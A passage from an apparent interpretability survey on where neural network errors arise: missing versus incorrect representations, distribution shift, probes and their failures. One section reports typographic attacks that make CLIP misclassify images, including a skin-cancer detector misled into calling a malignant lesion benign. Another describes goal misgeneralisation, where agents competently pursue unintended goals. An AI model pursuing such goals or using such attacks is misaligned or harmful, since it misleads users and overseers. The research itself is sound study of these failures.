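In an enrichment error, the early state doesn't favour the right answer. The error could be a missing representation or a misrepresentation, because the rule uses only the right answer's rank. An early state that strongly favours a wrong city and one that favours no city both fail the test, but only the first is a misrepresentation. A researcher could distinguish them by also checking the wrong answer's rank. The logit lens adds some uncertainty, because it only approximates what early layers encode and may miss a fact.

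In an extraction error, the vector at the name contains the right answer, but later layers select a different one. If we divide the network just after it computes that vector, the later part fails to use a correct representation. If we divide it just before the output, the vector at the end of the prompt already favours the wrong answer, so the fault is in the earlier part.

Yu and colleagues also tested which components caused the errors. They added random noise to the name until the model scored the right answer above the wrong one, then swapped individual states between the original and noisy runs and measured how each swap changed the relative scores. The states that mattered most for enrichment errors were in early layers at the name, while those for extraction errors were in later attention heads just before the answer. This difference in location supports the division into two kinds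 of error. The test only approximates a correcting intervention, because the noise may have weakened the wrong answer without adding anything true, and it could have changed many other properties too.

They then fine-tuned the models to strengthen the right answer in the early layers and weaken the wrong one in the attention heads. Afterwards, the chat version of Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of questions it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its earlier correct answers, compared with 82.3%. The repair is useful, but it can't show that any particular state had been false, because it taught the model the right answers and changed both stages at once.

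### Wrong answers that look like recall

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and worked. A model might wrongly say from this association that he was born in Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared such errors with errors about subjects for which a model has no strong associations, such as an invented birthplace for a little-known person.

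Researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and a similar model, Mistral. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

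Internally, the associated errors looked like correct answers. A probe on the last token's vector distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability the model gave to its answer was no better than chance at identifying associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity follows from how they sorted the errors, since both associated errors and correct answers depend heavily on the name. But in a separate test, damaging the vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt also affected the two groups in similar ways.

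For unassociated errors, the model tended to spread its probability over many answers, which suggests that a representation is missing. A model with no information about someone's birthplace may favour "Portland" only slightly over other cities, and it states a definite falsehood only because it has to name one city. For associated errors, the model concentrated its probability on a few answers, as it did for correct ones. These errors are better candidates for misrepresentation, because the state before the output strongly favours a false answer. Even so, the state at "Obama" may correctly represent a connection with Chicago, and the mistake may arise only when later layers treat that connection as a birthplace.

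Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, whereas extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's in the study by Yu and colleagues. The two categories sound alike, but the models, questions and sorting rules differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how often language models retrieve the wrong fact. The share of associated errors also varied with the subject's popularity, from about 1 in 95 errors for the least popular subjects to 14 in 48 for the most popular.

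Cheang and colleagues showed through interventions which states the answers depended on, but they did not replace a false state with a true one to see whether the answer improved. They also tried to train LLaMA to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors, and it wrongly refused 29.5% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them. If a false state closely resembles a true one, the model has little basis for learning which questions to refuse.

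### Facts that a model stores but does not retrieve

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing word, or when asked about it right after that passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. A model might encode a fact without knowing it in this sense if, for example, it could say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there.

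GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Models designed for reasoning could use it to recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The smaller Gemma 3 models failed to encode far more of the facts, 85% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

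The definitions make the gap between encoded and known facts look wide, because a fact counts as encoded after one successful completion and as unknown after one failed question. But reasoning could hardly recover so many facts if the models had not stored them.

"Encoding" here means storage in the model's weights, not what an encoder does with a particular input. A network can store a fact in its weights and still not represent it in a given layer's activations when processing a question. Calderon and colleagues looked only at answers, so their results can't show whether a recall failure begins in the early layers or during extraction. The results do show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model never learned the fact.

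### Images with nearly the same code

Many vision-language models pass an image through a separate encoder and give the resulting code to a language model. Engineers often train these encoders to match images with captions. A caption rarely mentions which way a dog is facing, so training may do little to make the encoder preserve this detail. Two photographs that a person can easily tell apart may then get nearly the same code.

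If the codes are identical, a model that always gives its most likely answer must answer "Which way is the dog facing?" in the same way for both. It will be wrong about one of them, however good the language model is. But whether that error is a misrepresentation depends on how the encoder treats other images. Suppose that the second number in the code is normally −1 for dogs facing left and 1 for dogs facing right, and that a left-facing dog and a right-facing dog get the same code:

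| How the encoder treats other dogs | Code for this pair | Left-facing dog | Right-facing dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes left from right | (10, −1) | Correct | Misrepresented as facing left |
| Distinguishes left from right | (10, 0) | Left open | Left open |
| Never distinguishes them | (10, 0) | Missing | Missing |

These classifications follow from Harding's distinction between missing and incorrect representations. The middle row is uncertain because the encoder usually tracks the direction, but the direction is undetermined for this pair.

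A researcher could change the second number from −1 to 1 for the misrepresented dog and see whether the answer changes to "right". If the encoder never distinguishes left from right, there is no number to correct, and engineers would have to retrain the encoder or add another one. The language model may still answer "left" because it has to output an answer. If its later layers then process the dog as facing left, a missing representation in the image encoder has led to a misrepresentation in the language model.

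Codes that are only *nearly* identical need more care. Researchers often compare codes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For the codes (10, 1) and (10, −1), it is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The codes are almost the same by this measure, but the second number distinguishes the dogs perfectly. If the language model fails to use that number, the encoder is not at fault. A high similarity score is good for finding suspicious pairs, but researchers need a probe trained on other images to tell whether the code has lost the difference.

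### Letters hidden inside tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser normally divides it into chunks, rather than individual letters, and replaces each chunk with an identifying number. The model uses that number to look up a vector. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two vectors, and the identifying numbers don't show that the word contains three r's. The model has to learn the spelling of each chunk from other evidence in its training data.

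The tokeniser preserves information about spelling, since anyone with the list of chunks can recover the exact text. Each chunk has its own vector, so the vector determines the chunk and therefore its letters. This would be true even if the vectors were random, so mutual information is a poor guide to whether they reflect spelling. To find that out, researchers should test a probe on chunks that were not in its training data. The probe can succeed on these if the vectors reflect spelling systematically, but will fail if it has only memorised a list of chunks.

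A model that says "strawberry" has two r's could be making any of several errors. The vector for "berry" may carry no usable information about its letters, in which case the representation is missing and the model guesses. If the vectors generally do reflect spelling but the one for "berry" marks it as having a single r, that is a misrepresentation, and the model would add that r to the one in "straw" and get two. Or the vectors for "straw" and "berry" may both be right, and later layers may add the counts incorrectly. The models that miscounted repeated words had a correct count early in the network and still gave a wrong answer.

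Writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" is a simple check, because each letter will then usually be in its own chunk. If the model now counts correctly, its counting procedure works, and the original problem was probably in getting from the chunks to the letters. The check doesn't show whether the spelling was missing from the encoding or encoded incorrectly. It may also be unclear where the spelling should be stored. Later layers could have learned each chunk's letters and use the initial vector only to identify the chunk. An error in what they learned would then arise after the vector is looked up, and changing the vector would be the wrong repair.

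Tokenisation can also mislead researchers who study other properties. In Brzezinka's test, the number of tokens in an athlete's name separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models, because the invented names tended to split into more tokens. For writers and musicians, token count did no better than chance or barely better. The models' activity still separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in those groups, so the familiarity signal was not just a by-product of how the tokeniser split the names.

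### Showing that the encoder is at fault

A researcher should first check that the answer is really wrong. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterwards, according to an exact-match test. In 77.3% of cases, the only problem was the format or length of the answer. A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the correct answers, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased the facts.

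To locate the source of a genuine error, the researcher needs to find the earliest layer that represents the property incorrectly. If a probe finds the property represented correctly at layer 8 and incorrectly at layer 12, the fault probably arose between them. When an image encoder feeds a language model, the natural place to check is where the encoder's code enters the language model. If the code is already wrong there, the language model did not cause the error.

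Correcting the state and seeing the output improve is important evidence, but it isn't enough. Suppose that a state of 1 correctly marks "waltzes" as a noun, and that faulty later layers compute

$$P(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(3h - 6)$$

The probability is 0.05. Raising the state to 3 increases the probability to 0.95, even though the state was already correct, because the edit compensates for a fault later in the network. The researcher should therefore check that the state was false before the edit, and move it only to a value it normally takes on inputs the network handles correctly.

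Activation patching in both directions provides a further check. The researcher takes two similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it gets wrong, and swaps the suspect part of their states. If that part contains the error, the answers should swap too. For the misrepresented dog, patching in the code of a correctly encoded right-facing dog should make the model answer "right", and patching the faulty code into the other input should make it answer "left". If the model still answers "left" when it receives the good code, the problem is in the language model.

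The Karpathy example comes close to passing this test. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Activating the known-answer features made it invent one, just as suppressing such features for Karpathy made it refuse. But the example lacks independent evidence that the "known answer" signal was false for Karpathy. If the model could name one of his papers when asked differently, the signal would have been correct, and the fault would lie in retrieving the answer.

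## What happens when the encoder works as trained but the inputs change?

In Harding's second route to an incorrect representation, the encoder processes its inputs exactly as it did in training, but a distribution shift has changed which inputs it receives. As a result, a state that used to be good evidence for a property no longer is. Harding calls such an environment "uncooperative". Some philosophers would not call the resulting states misrepresentations, but the network still gives wrong answers.

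### How a reliable cue becomes misleading

Suppose engineers train a network to detect cows, and half of the training images show one. A patch that looks like grass appears in 90% of the cow images and 5% of the others. If an internal state is active whenever this cue is present, then an active state makes a cow very likely:

$$P(\text{cow} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.5}{0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.95$$

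A customer then uses the network in a place where the cows stand on sand and the dogs play on lawns. Half of the images still show cows, but the cue now appears in 20% of the cow images and 40% of the others:

$$P(\text{cow} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.5}{0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.40 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

The encoder has not changed. The same colours and textures activate the same state, and later layers still treat it as strong evidence of a cow.

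| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cow when the cue is present | 95% | 33% |
| Chance of a cow when the cue is absent | 10% | 57% |
| Accuracy of answering "cow" exactly when the cue is present | 92.5% | 40% |
| Information that the cue carries about cows | 0.62 bits | 0.03 bits |

A network that relies on this cue now does worse than a coin toss.

A change in how common cows are has a milder effect. Suppose the cue still appears in 90% of cow images and 5% of others, but only one image in 100 shows a cow. An image with the cue has only a 15% chance of showing a cow. But the cue is still good evidence, because it is 18 times as common in cow images as in others. Engineers can correct for the change by raising the amount of evidence required for the network to output "cow". That adjustment would not help the customer with the sandy fields, because in that customer's images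 the cue is evidence against a cow.

### Three effects of a shift

We can't determine from the arithmetic what went wrong inside the network, because that depends on what else the network computes. For example, the network might label a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "cow".

The network may have only one state relevant to whether an image shows a cow, which training tied to grass and later layers use to detect cows. For the dog on the lawn, this state is in the range it normally has for cows. It misrepresents the image because it leads later layers to treat the dog as a cow.

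A shift can also leave the encoder with no usable information. If the customer's camera takes pictures at night, every photograph may produce nearly the same state, between the usual ranges for cows and for other images, and the answer is then a guess. However, a cue can lose all its information about cows and still produce states in the cow range. If the grass-like patch appeared in 30% of cow images and 30% of others, it would not help distinguish them, but it would still put the state for a dog on a lawn in the cow range.

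Or the network may have separate states for the background and the animal's shape, both of them correct. The dog really is on grass, and it really isn't shaped like a cow. The fault is then in the output layer, which gives the background too much weight. Let $g$ be 1 for grass and −1 for no grass, and let $s$ be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for any other shape. Suppose the output layer computes

$$P(\text{cow}) = \sigma(3g + s)$$

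The dog on the lawn has $g = 1$ and $s = -1$, so the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.88. If engineers change the formula to $\sigma(0.5g + 3s)$, the probability falls to 0.08, although both states are unchanged.

### Retraining only the last layer

Engineers can easily test this last possibility by freezing the encoder and training a new output layer on examples in which the misleading cue is no longer correlated with the label. If accuracy recovers, the activations already contained the information the network needed.

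Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this method to several standard tasks. One, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images (all but 240 of 4,795). They measured "worst-group accuracy", the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the network handles worst. This indicates how the network would do if a shift made that combination common.

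| Task | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

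The last two tasks used BERT. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, fell in every case because the cue helps on data like the training set. The original output layer suited the inputs it was trained on and became a poor fit only when the mix of groups changed.

These results show that the right information was present, but they don't quite show that the states were correct. A new output layer could also learn to decode states that a shift had systematically reversed, as with the prism glasses. Another Waterbirds experiment gives better evidence because it kept the original output layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The original output layer could therefore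 already use the bird's features correctly, and the background had been outweighing them. They also found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as the weighting explanation predicts.

The explanation has limits. In another experiment, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. The digit always agreed with the label in training, and the network failed on every image in the worst test group, where the two halves disagreed. When the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new classifier could still recover it from the frozen features. When it showed a car or a truck, the new classifier could not do so reliably, which suggests that the network was closer to lacking a representation of the bottom half than to neglecting one.

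*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that networks learn easy, misleading features faster than the features that matter, so the misleading ones dominate the output early in training.

Once the easy features account for every training label, the network gains little from learning harder ones. Even when both kinds are present, a new output layer may recover only part of what full training could achieve. When a picture's shape and texture conflict, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, image networks tend to classify it by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without their normal textures. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%.

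Later work also found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that it can improve performance on the worst groups in medical data and still leave the network susceptible to misleading cues. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues studied why the method sometimes seems to help even without carefully balanced data, and found that the gains came mainly from a better balance of groups in the retraining data. Retraining brought no improvement when the balance matched the original training data. A new output layer therefore needs examples that separate the cue from the label, or it will learn to rely on the cue again.

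*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a formula for worst-group error in a simplified setting. The error depends on how strongly the classifier follows the misleading cue and how strongly it follows the relevant features. Engineers may therefore have to strengthen the relevant features as well as suppress the cue. Changing the output layer has limited benefit if the encoder represents those features poorly.

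### Written words that override the object

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors for a list of possible captions. People can often make CLIP misclassify an object by writing the wrong word on it, which researchers call a typographic attack.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tested such attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After the researchers wrote "pizza" across the picture eight times, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. In tests on 1,000 images, adding the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and adding "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. An OpenAI article on the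 same research describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Like the grass, the writing on an object is a useful cue because it usually matches what the object is, as on a cereal box. It stops being useful when someone mislabels the object.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside five CLIP models of different sizes. They overlaid wrong words on pictures and trained two probes at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time. A small set of attention heads, at most about a tenth of the total, carried the information about the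 word to the token that summarises the whole image. Setting these heads' contributions to that token to zero raised accuracy on one set of attacked images by 17 to 22 percentage points and changed accuracy on the ordinary versions by less than one point.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images by looking for heads whose components responded to pictures that had little in common except writing. Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy on one benchmark from 45.6% to 82.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 point. A gentler version suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. It reached 76.8% on the benchmark and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.2 points.

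These findings suggest that CLIP often represents both the object and the word correctly, and that the word then has too much influence on the final vector. The failure comes from later processing if we divide the network before the word-carrying heads. If we divide it at the final vector instead, the vector for the chihuahua is closer to "pizza" than to "chihuahua", which is an error for a user who wants to identify objects. It is less clearly an error by the standard of CLIP's training, since a good caption might mention large writing in a picture. A researcher could add "a chihuahua with the word pizza written on it" to the list of captions. If the final vector were closest to this caption, it would have preserved both facts, and the original list would have been part of the problem.

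Removing the heads' contributions erases a true signal, that the word "pizza" is present. So here too, a better answer after an edit does not show that a state was false.

Hufe and colleagues found that typographic attacks, which add text to an image, reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based skin cancer detector by up to 22% and could make it classify a malignant lesion as benign. Disabling the word-carrying heads restored much of the lost accuracy.

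### Accurate perception and the wrong aim

A shift in inputs can also reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first explicit examples in agents that use deep neural networks to learn from rewards. The usual cause resembles the misleading cue. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains that a proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not in deployment.

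In one case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), designers wanted an agent to travel to rewarding points, but the agent learned to imitate a demonstrator. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the demonstrator goes to rewarding points. If the demonstrator goes elsewhere, the agent will skilfully follow it to the wrong places.

Such an agent may represent its surroundings accurately. It has to track the demonstrator and find a path, and it can do both correctly while earning no reward. Better perception might even make the failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model that predicts how the world changes and another that predicts its reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

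However, behaviour alone cannot establish that the agent's perception is accurate. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines the failure by capabilities and behaviour, without requiring any internal representation of a goal. The agent might follow a bad demonstrator because some internal state falsely marks the next stop as rewarding. If a researcher found and corrected such a state and the agent stopped following, the false state would explain the failure. Otherwise, the agent's aim would be the more likely explanation.

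### When the probe is wrong

A researcher who suspects a misrepresentation after the inputs change often relies on a probe trained before the change. But the probe is also a trained classifier, so it can depend on a misleading cue, as the cow detector did.

Suppose the first number in a language model's state, $h_1$, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 for textbook style and −1 for casual style. The model's later layers use only $h_1$ to judge truth. If most of the true statements in the probe's training data came from textbooks, the probe might learn

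$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(h_1 + 3h_2)$$

For a true statement in casual style, the state is $(1, -1)$ and the probe gives "true" a probability of 0.12. The researcher would conclude that the model misrepresents the statement as false, but the only error is in the measurement.

Recent studies suggest that this happens often. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct. The probes did worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on, especially when the answers were long. Yet new probes trained and tested on each kind of data separately still worked well, so the information was still present, but its relation to the internal states had changed.

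*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other statements, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, so the model encoded truth in a way that a single probe could read.

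Some input changes harm probes more than others. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the truth of medical answers largely kept working when the writing style changed, but failed on negated statements and on questions from a different source, even when both sources were exams. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that long inputs and conversations with several turns were also difficult. A probe's confidence is little help in detecting these failures. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes that could answer only "true" or "false" were often confident about statements that were neither.

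*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes the failure to the models instead. Its probes became steadily worse at separating true statements from false ones as the wording became less familiar, and it concludes that the models' own representations of truth degrade. The probes' decline fits either explanation. But the study also used a method that prompts the model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and this method's performance declined more steeply than the probes' did. A badly fitted probe cannot explain that result, so some of the loss is probably in the model. That loss may not be in the internal state that the probes examined, because the model's answer also depends on later layers.

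The inputs can change enough to cause this problem within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers in the internal states of Google's Gemma 3 model. They summarised its readings by a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

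Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall. It became negative after a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe may have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers included opposite-day examples when training probes for later experiments.

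The readings still reversed in other conversations. In a replayed dialogue in which a model discusses its own consciousness, the margin became negative for questions on that topic but stayed positive for general science questions. In a scripted debate between two models, it swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect.

The model may have come to misrepresent itself as conscious. Alternatively, the probe may read what the model's current character would assert. A character who claims to be conscious can still agree that sound does not travel through a vacuum, which would explain why the science questions were unaffected. In that case, the state is correct about the character, much as a model can correctly represent what a flat-earther would say. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, but they measured the states after the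 answer, so they could not easily test whether those states cause the model's answers.

As with the prism glasses, a new probe trained after the shift can't show whether the state is false. The later layers are a better guide because their weights haven't changed. A researcher can edit the state along the old probe's direction on the new inputs and watch the output. If the output responds as it did before the shift, the later layers still use that direction as they did before, and a wrong reading from the old probe is good evidence of a misrepresentation. If only edits along the new probe's direction have that effect, the old probe's reading was probably a measurement error. The researcher has to run this test at the point where the suspected error occurs, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same edit could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

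## When does a network fail although its internal representation is correct?

If BERT correctly marks "waltzes" as a noun but still rejects the sentence, the error is in how its later layers use the vector. Because the vector is correct, this is not a misrepresentation, and engineers would have to change how those layers respond to it.

Researchers have reported many cases in which a network apparently fails to use a correct representation. Typically, a probe can decode the right answer from the network's activations even though the network outputs a wrong one. This suggests, but does not show, that the network represented the right answer.

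### Decodable but unused

Suppose a network has to add two numbers, and its state encodes a 3 and a 4. A flexible probe trained on correct sums can learn to add, so it will output 7 even if no part of the network has computed the sum. In that case, only the probe represents the sum correctly. Even if the network did compute the sum, its later layers might not use it, and an unused state is not a representation in the stricter sense of the word.

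Baker and colleagues separate four conditions that "decodable" can refer to: a state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that later processing can handle, and the system uses it. The signals that leave the retina, for example, carry useful information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that is hard to read. A state can meet the first three conditions without affecting behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether such a state is a representation.

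A state that the network fails to use on one input can still be a representation if the network relies on the same kind of state when it succeeds. For example, later layers that normally use part-of-speech information can fail to use it for one sentence. A convincing study of such a failure therefore has to show that the state was correct on the failed input and that later layers respond to states of that kind. A probe can provide evidence that the state was correct, but showing that later layers respond to such states requires an intervention.

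### Images that the language model barely uses

In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models' answers with those their encoders alone could support. They paired each of four encoders with the language model Vicuna and left the encoder's weights unchanged.

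In a typical task, one picture has a marked point, a second picture has four, and the model has to choose the point that matches. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its vectors for the points and chose the most similar one. Only the task about depth required a trained probe. They also gave the full models blank images. These are the accuracies for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images:

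| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match a point across changes of view or lighting | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
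| Find the image with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

The information was still present later in the model. The same comparisons generally worked on vectors from the adapter and from most layers of the language model, although accuracy on some tasks fell sharply in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks and also reduced the model's tendency to favour certain answer letters regardless of the image.

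These results locate the problem after the encoder, but they don't show that the models had represented the right answers. The researchers compared the vectors themselves, so the encoder got the appearance of each point right, but the network may not have represented which points matched. A blank image gave nearly the same accuracy, so there is little sign that the models used the visual information for these tasks. A fine-tuned language model could use it, which shows that the format was usable but not that the original models used the information.

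The language model is not always the weak part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that, in three models with CLIP encoders, the language model could largely make up for the loss when the attention that builds up the visual representations was disrupted. The experiments tested semantic information, which CLIP's training on captions favours, whereas several of Fu and colleagues' tasks concern details that captions rarely mention.

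One possible cause is that visual and linguistic states are organised differently. A linear adapter can translate every concept correctly only if each linear relation among the visual vectors also holds among the linguistic ones. For instance, if the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the word vectors must add up the same way. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested such relations with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The text models placed the right concept among their ten closest matches over 75% of the time, and the vision models less than 45% of the time. In another experiment, a combined model failed to recognise a concept that both its parts had learned if the paired training data left that concept out.

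Whether such a failure is a failure to use correct information depends on the adapter's output for the unfamiliar concept. If the output for a zebra falls in the region that the language model normally interprets as horses, the representation is correct before the adapter but incorrect after it. If the language model can't interpret the output, the network has correct visual information but doesn't use it.

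*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) comes closer to intervening on how a model uses what it represents. It found that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. Masking the image to highlight the regions these layers attended to improved accuracy in four families of models, without any training. The method uses the model's own attention, so it doesn't need to be given the answer. But a model can attend to the right region without representing its contents correctly, so the highlighting may have improved the representation as well as its use.

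### Counts and sums

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, asked four vision-language models to count up to nine objects in simple pictures. The smallest, InternVL2-1B, was right only 24% to 30% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. The researchers trained one group of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer, both from the vector at the last text token. Averaged across models, all but the simplest probes scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. Probes could read the true count at earlier layers than the model's answer, and the two kinds of probe relied on largely different directions in the activations.

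They then tested whether the direction for the true count affected the output of InternVL2-1B. If $w_y$ is the probe's weight vector for the true count and $w_{\hat{y}}$ is the one for the model's wrong answer, the edit moves the state $x$ along the difference:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ scales it to the typical size of the state's entries. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Edits along random directions never helped much and did harm at high strengths.

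This result answers part of the objection, because it shows that later layers respond to the direction the probe found. However, the researchers used the true count to choose the direction, so the edit itself supplied the right answer. It might have worked just as well if the state had contained no trace of that answer. Steering towards a wrong count would show how much the edit can do by itself. A cleaner test would amplify whatever count the probe reads, without using the true count.

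El-Shangiti and colleagues also used probes to decide when to ask a model to reconsider its answer. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy on the same pictures from 34.6% to 50.2%. But asking it to reconsider the same number of randomly chosen answers raised accuracy to 45.7%, so most of the gain came from asking again.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on adding two three-digit numbers. The researchers chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong, then trained probes on its state at the equals sign. In the later layers, probes identified the first digit of the correct answer over 90% of the time. Even if such a probe was right about every sum that the model got right, it must also have been right about at least 80% of the sums that the model got wrong.

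Sun and colleagues considered whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could read the correct sum only in much later layers. If the probes needed only the two numbers, they should have been able to produce the sum at layer 5. It is therefore unlikely that they did all of the addition, though later layers may also encode the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. For example, the correct digit might be a close second to the wrong one. The model's internal state would then be nearly undecided, and it would be misleading to say that the model had the right answer but failed to use it.

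The probes also worked on the individual steps of word problems. When asked to redo the steps that a probe had flagged, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and introduced no errors into the correct ones. This method is useful to engineers, but it doesn't edit the internal state directly, so it can't show whether later layers use the information that the probe reads.

### Answers that the model does not choose

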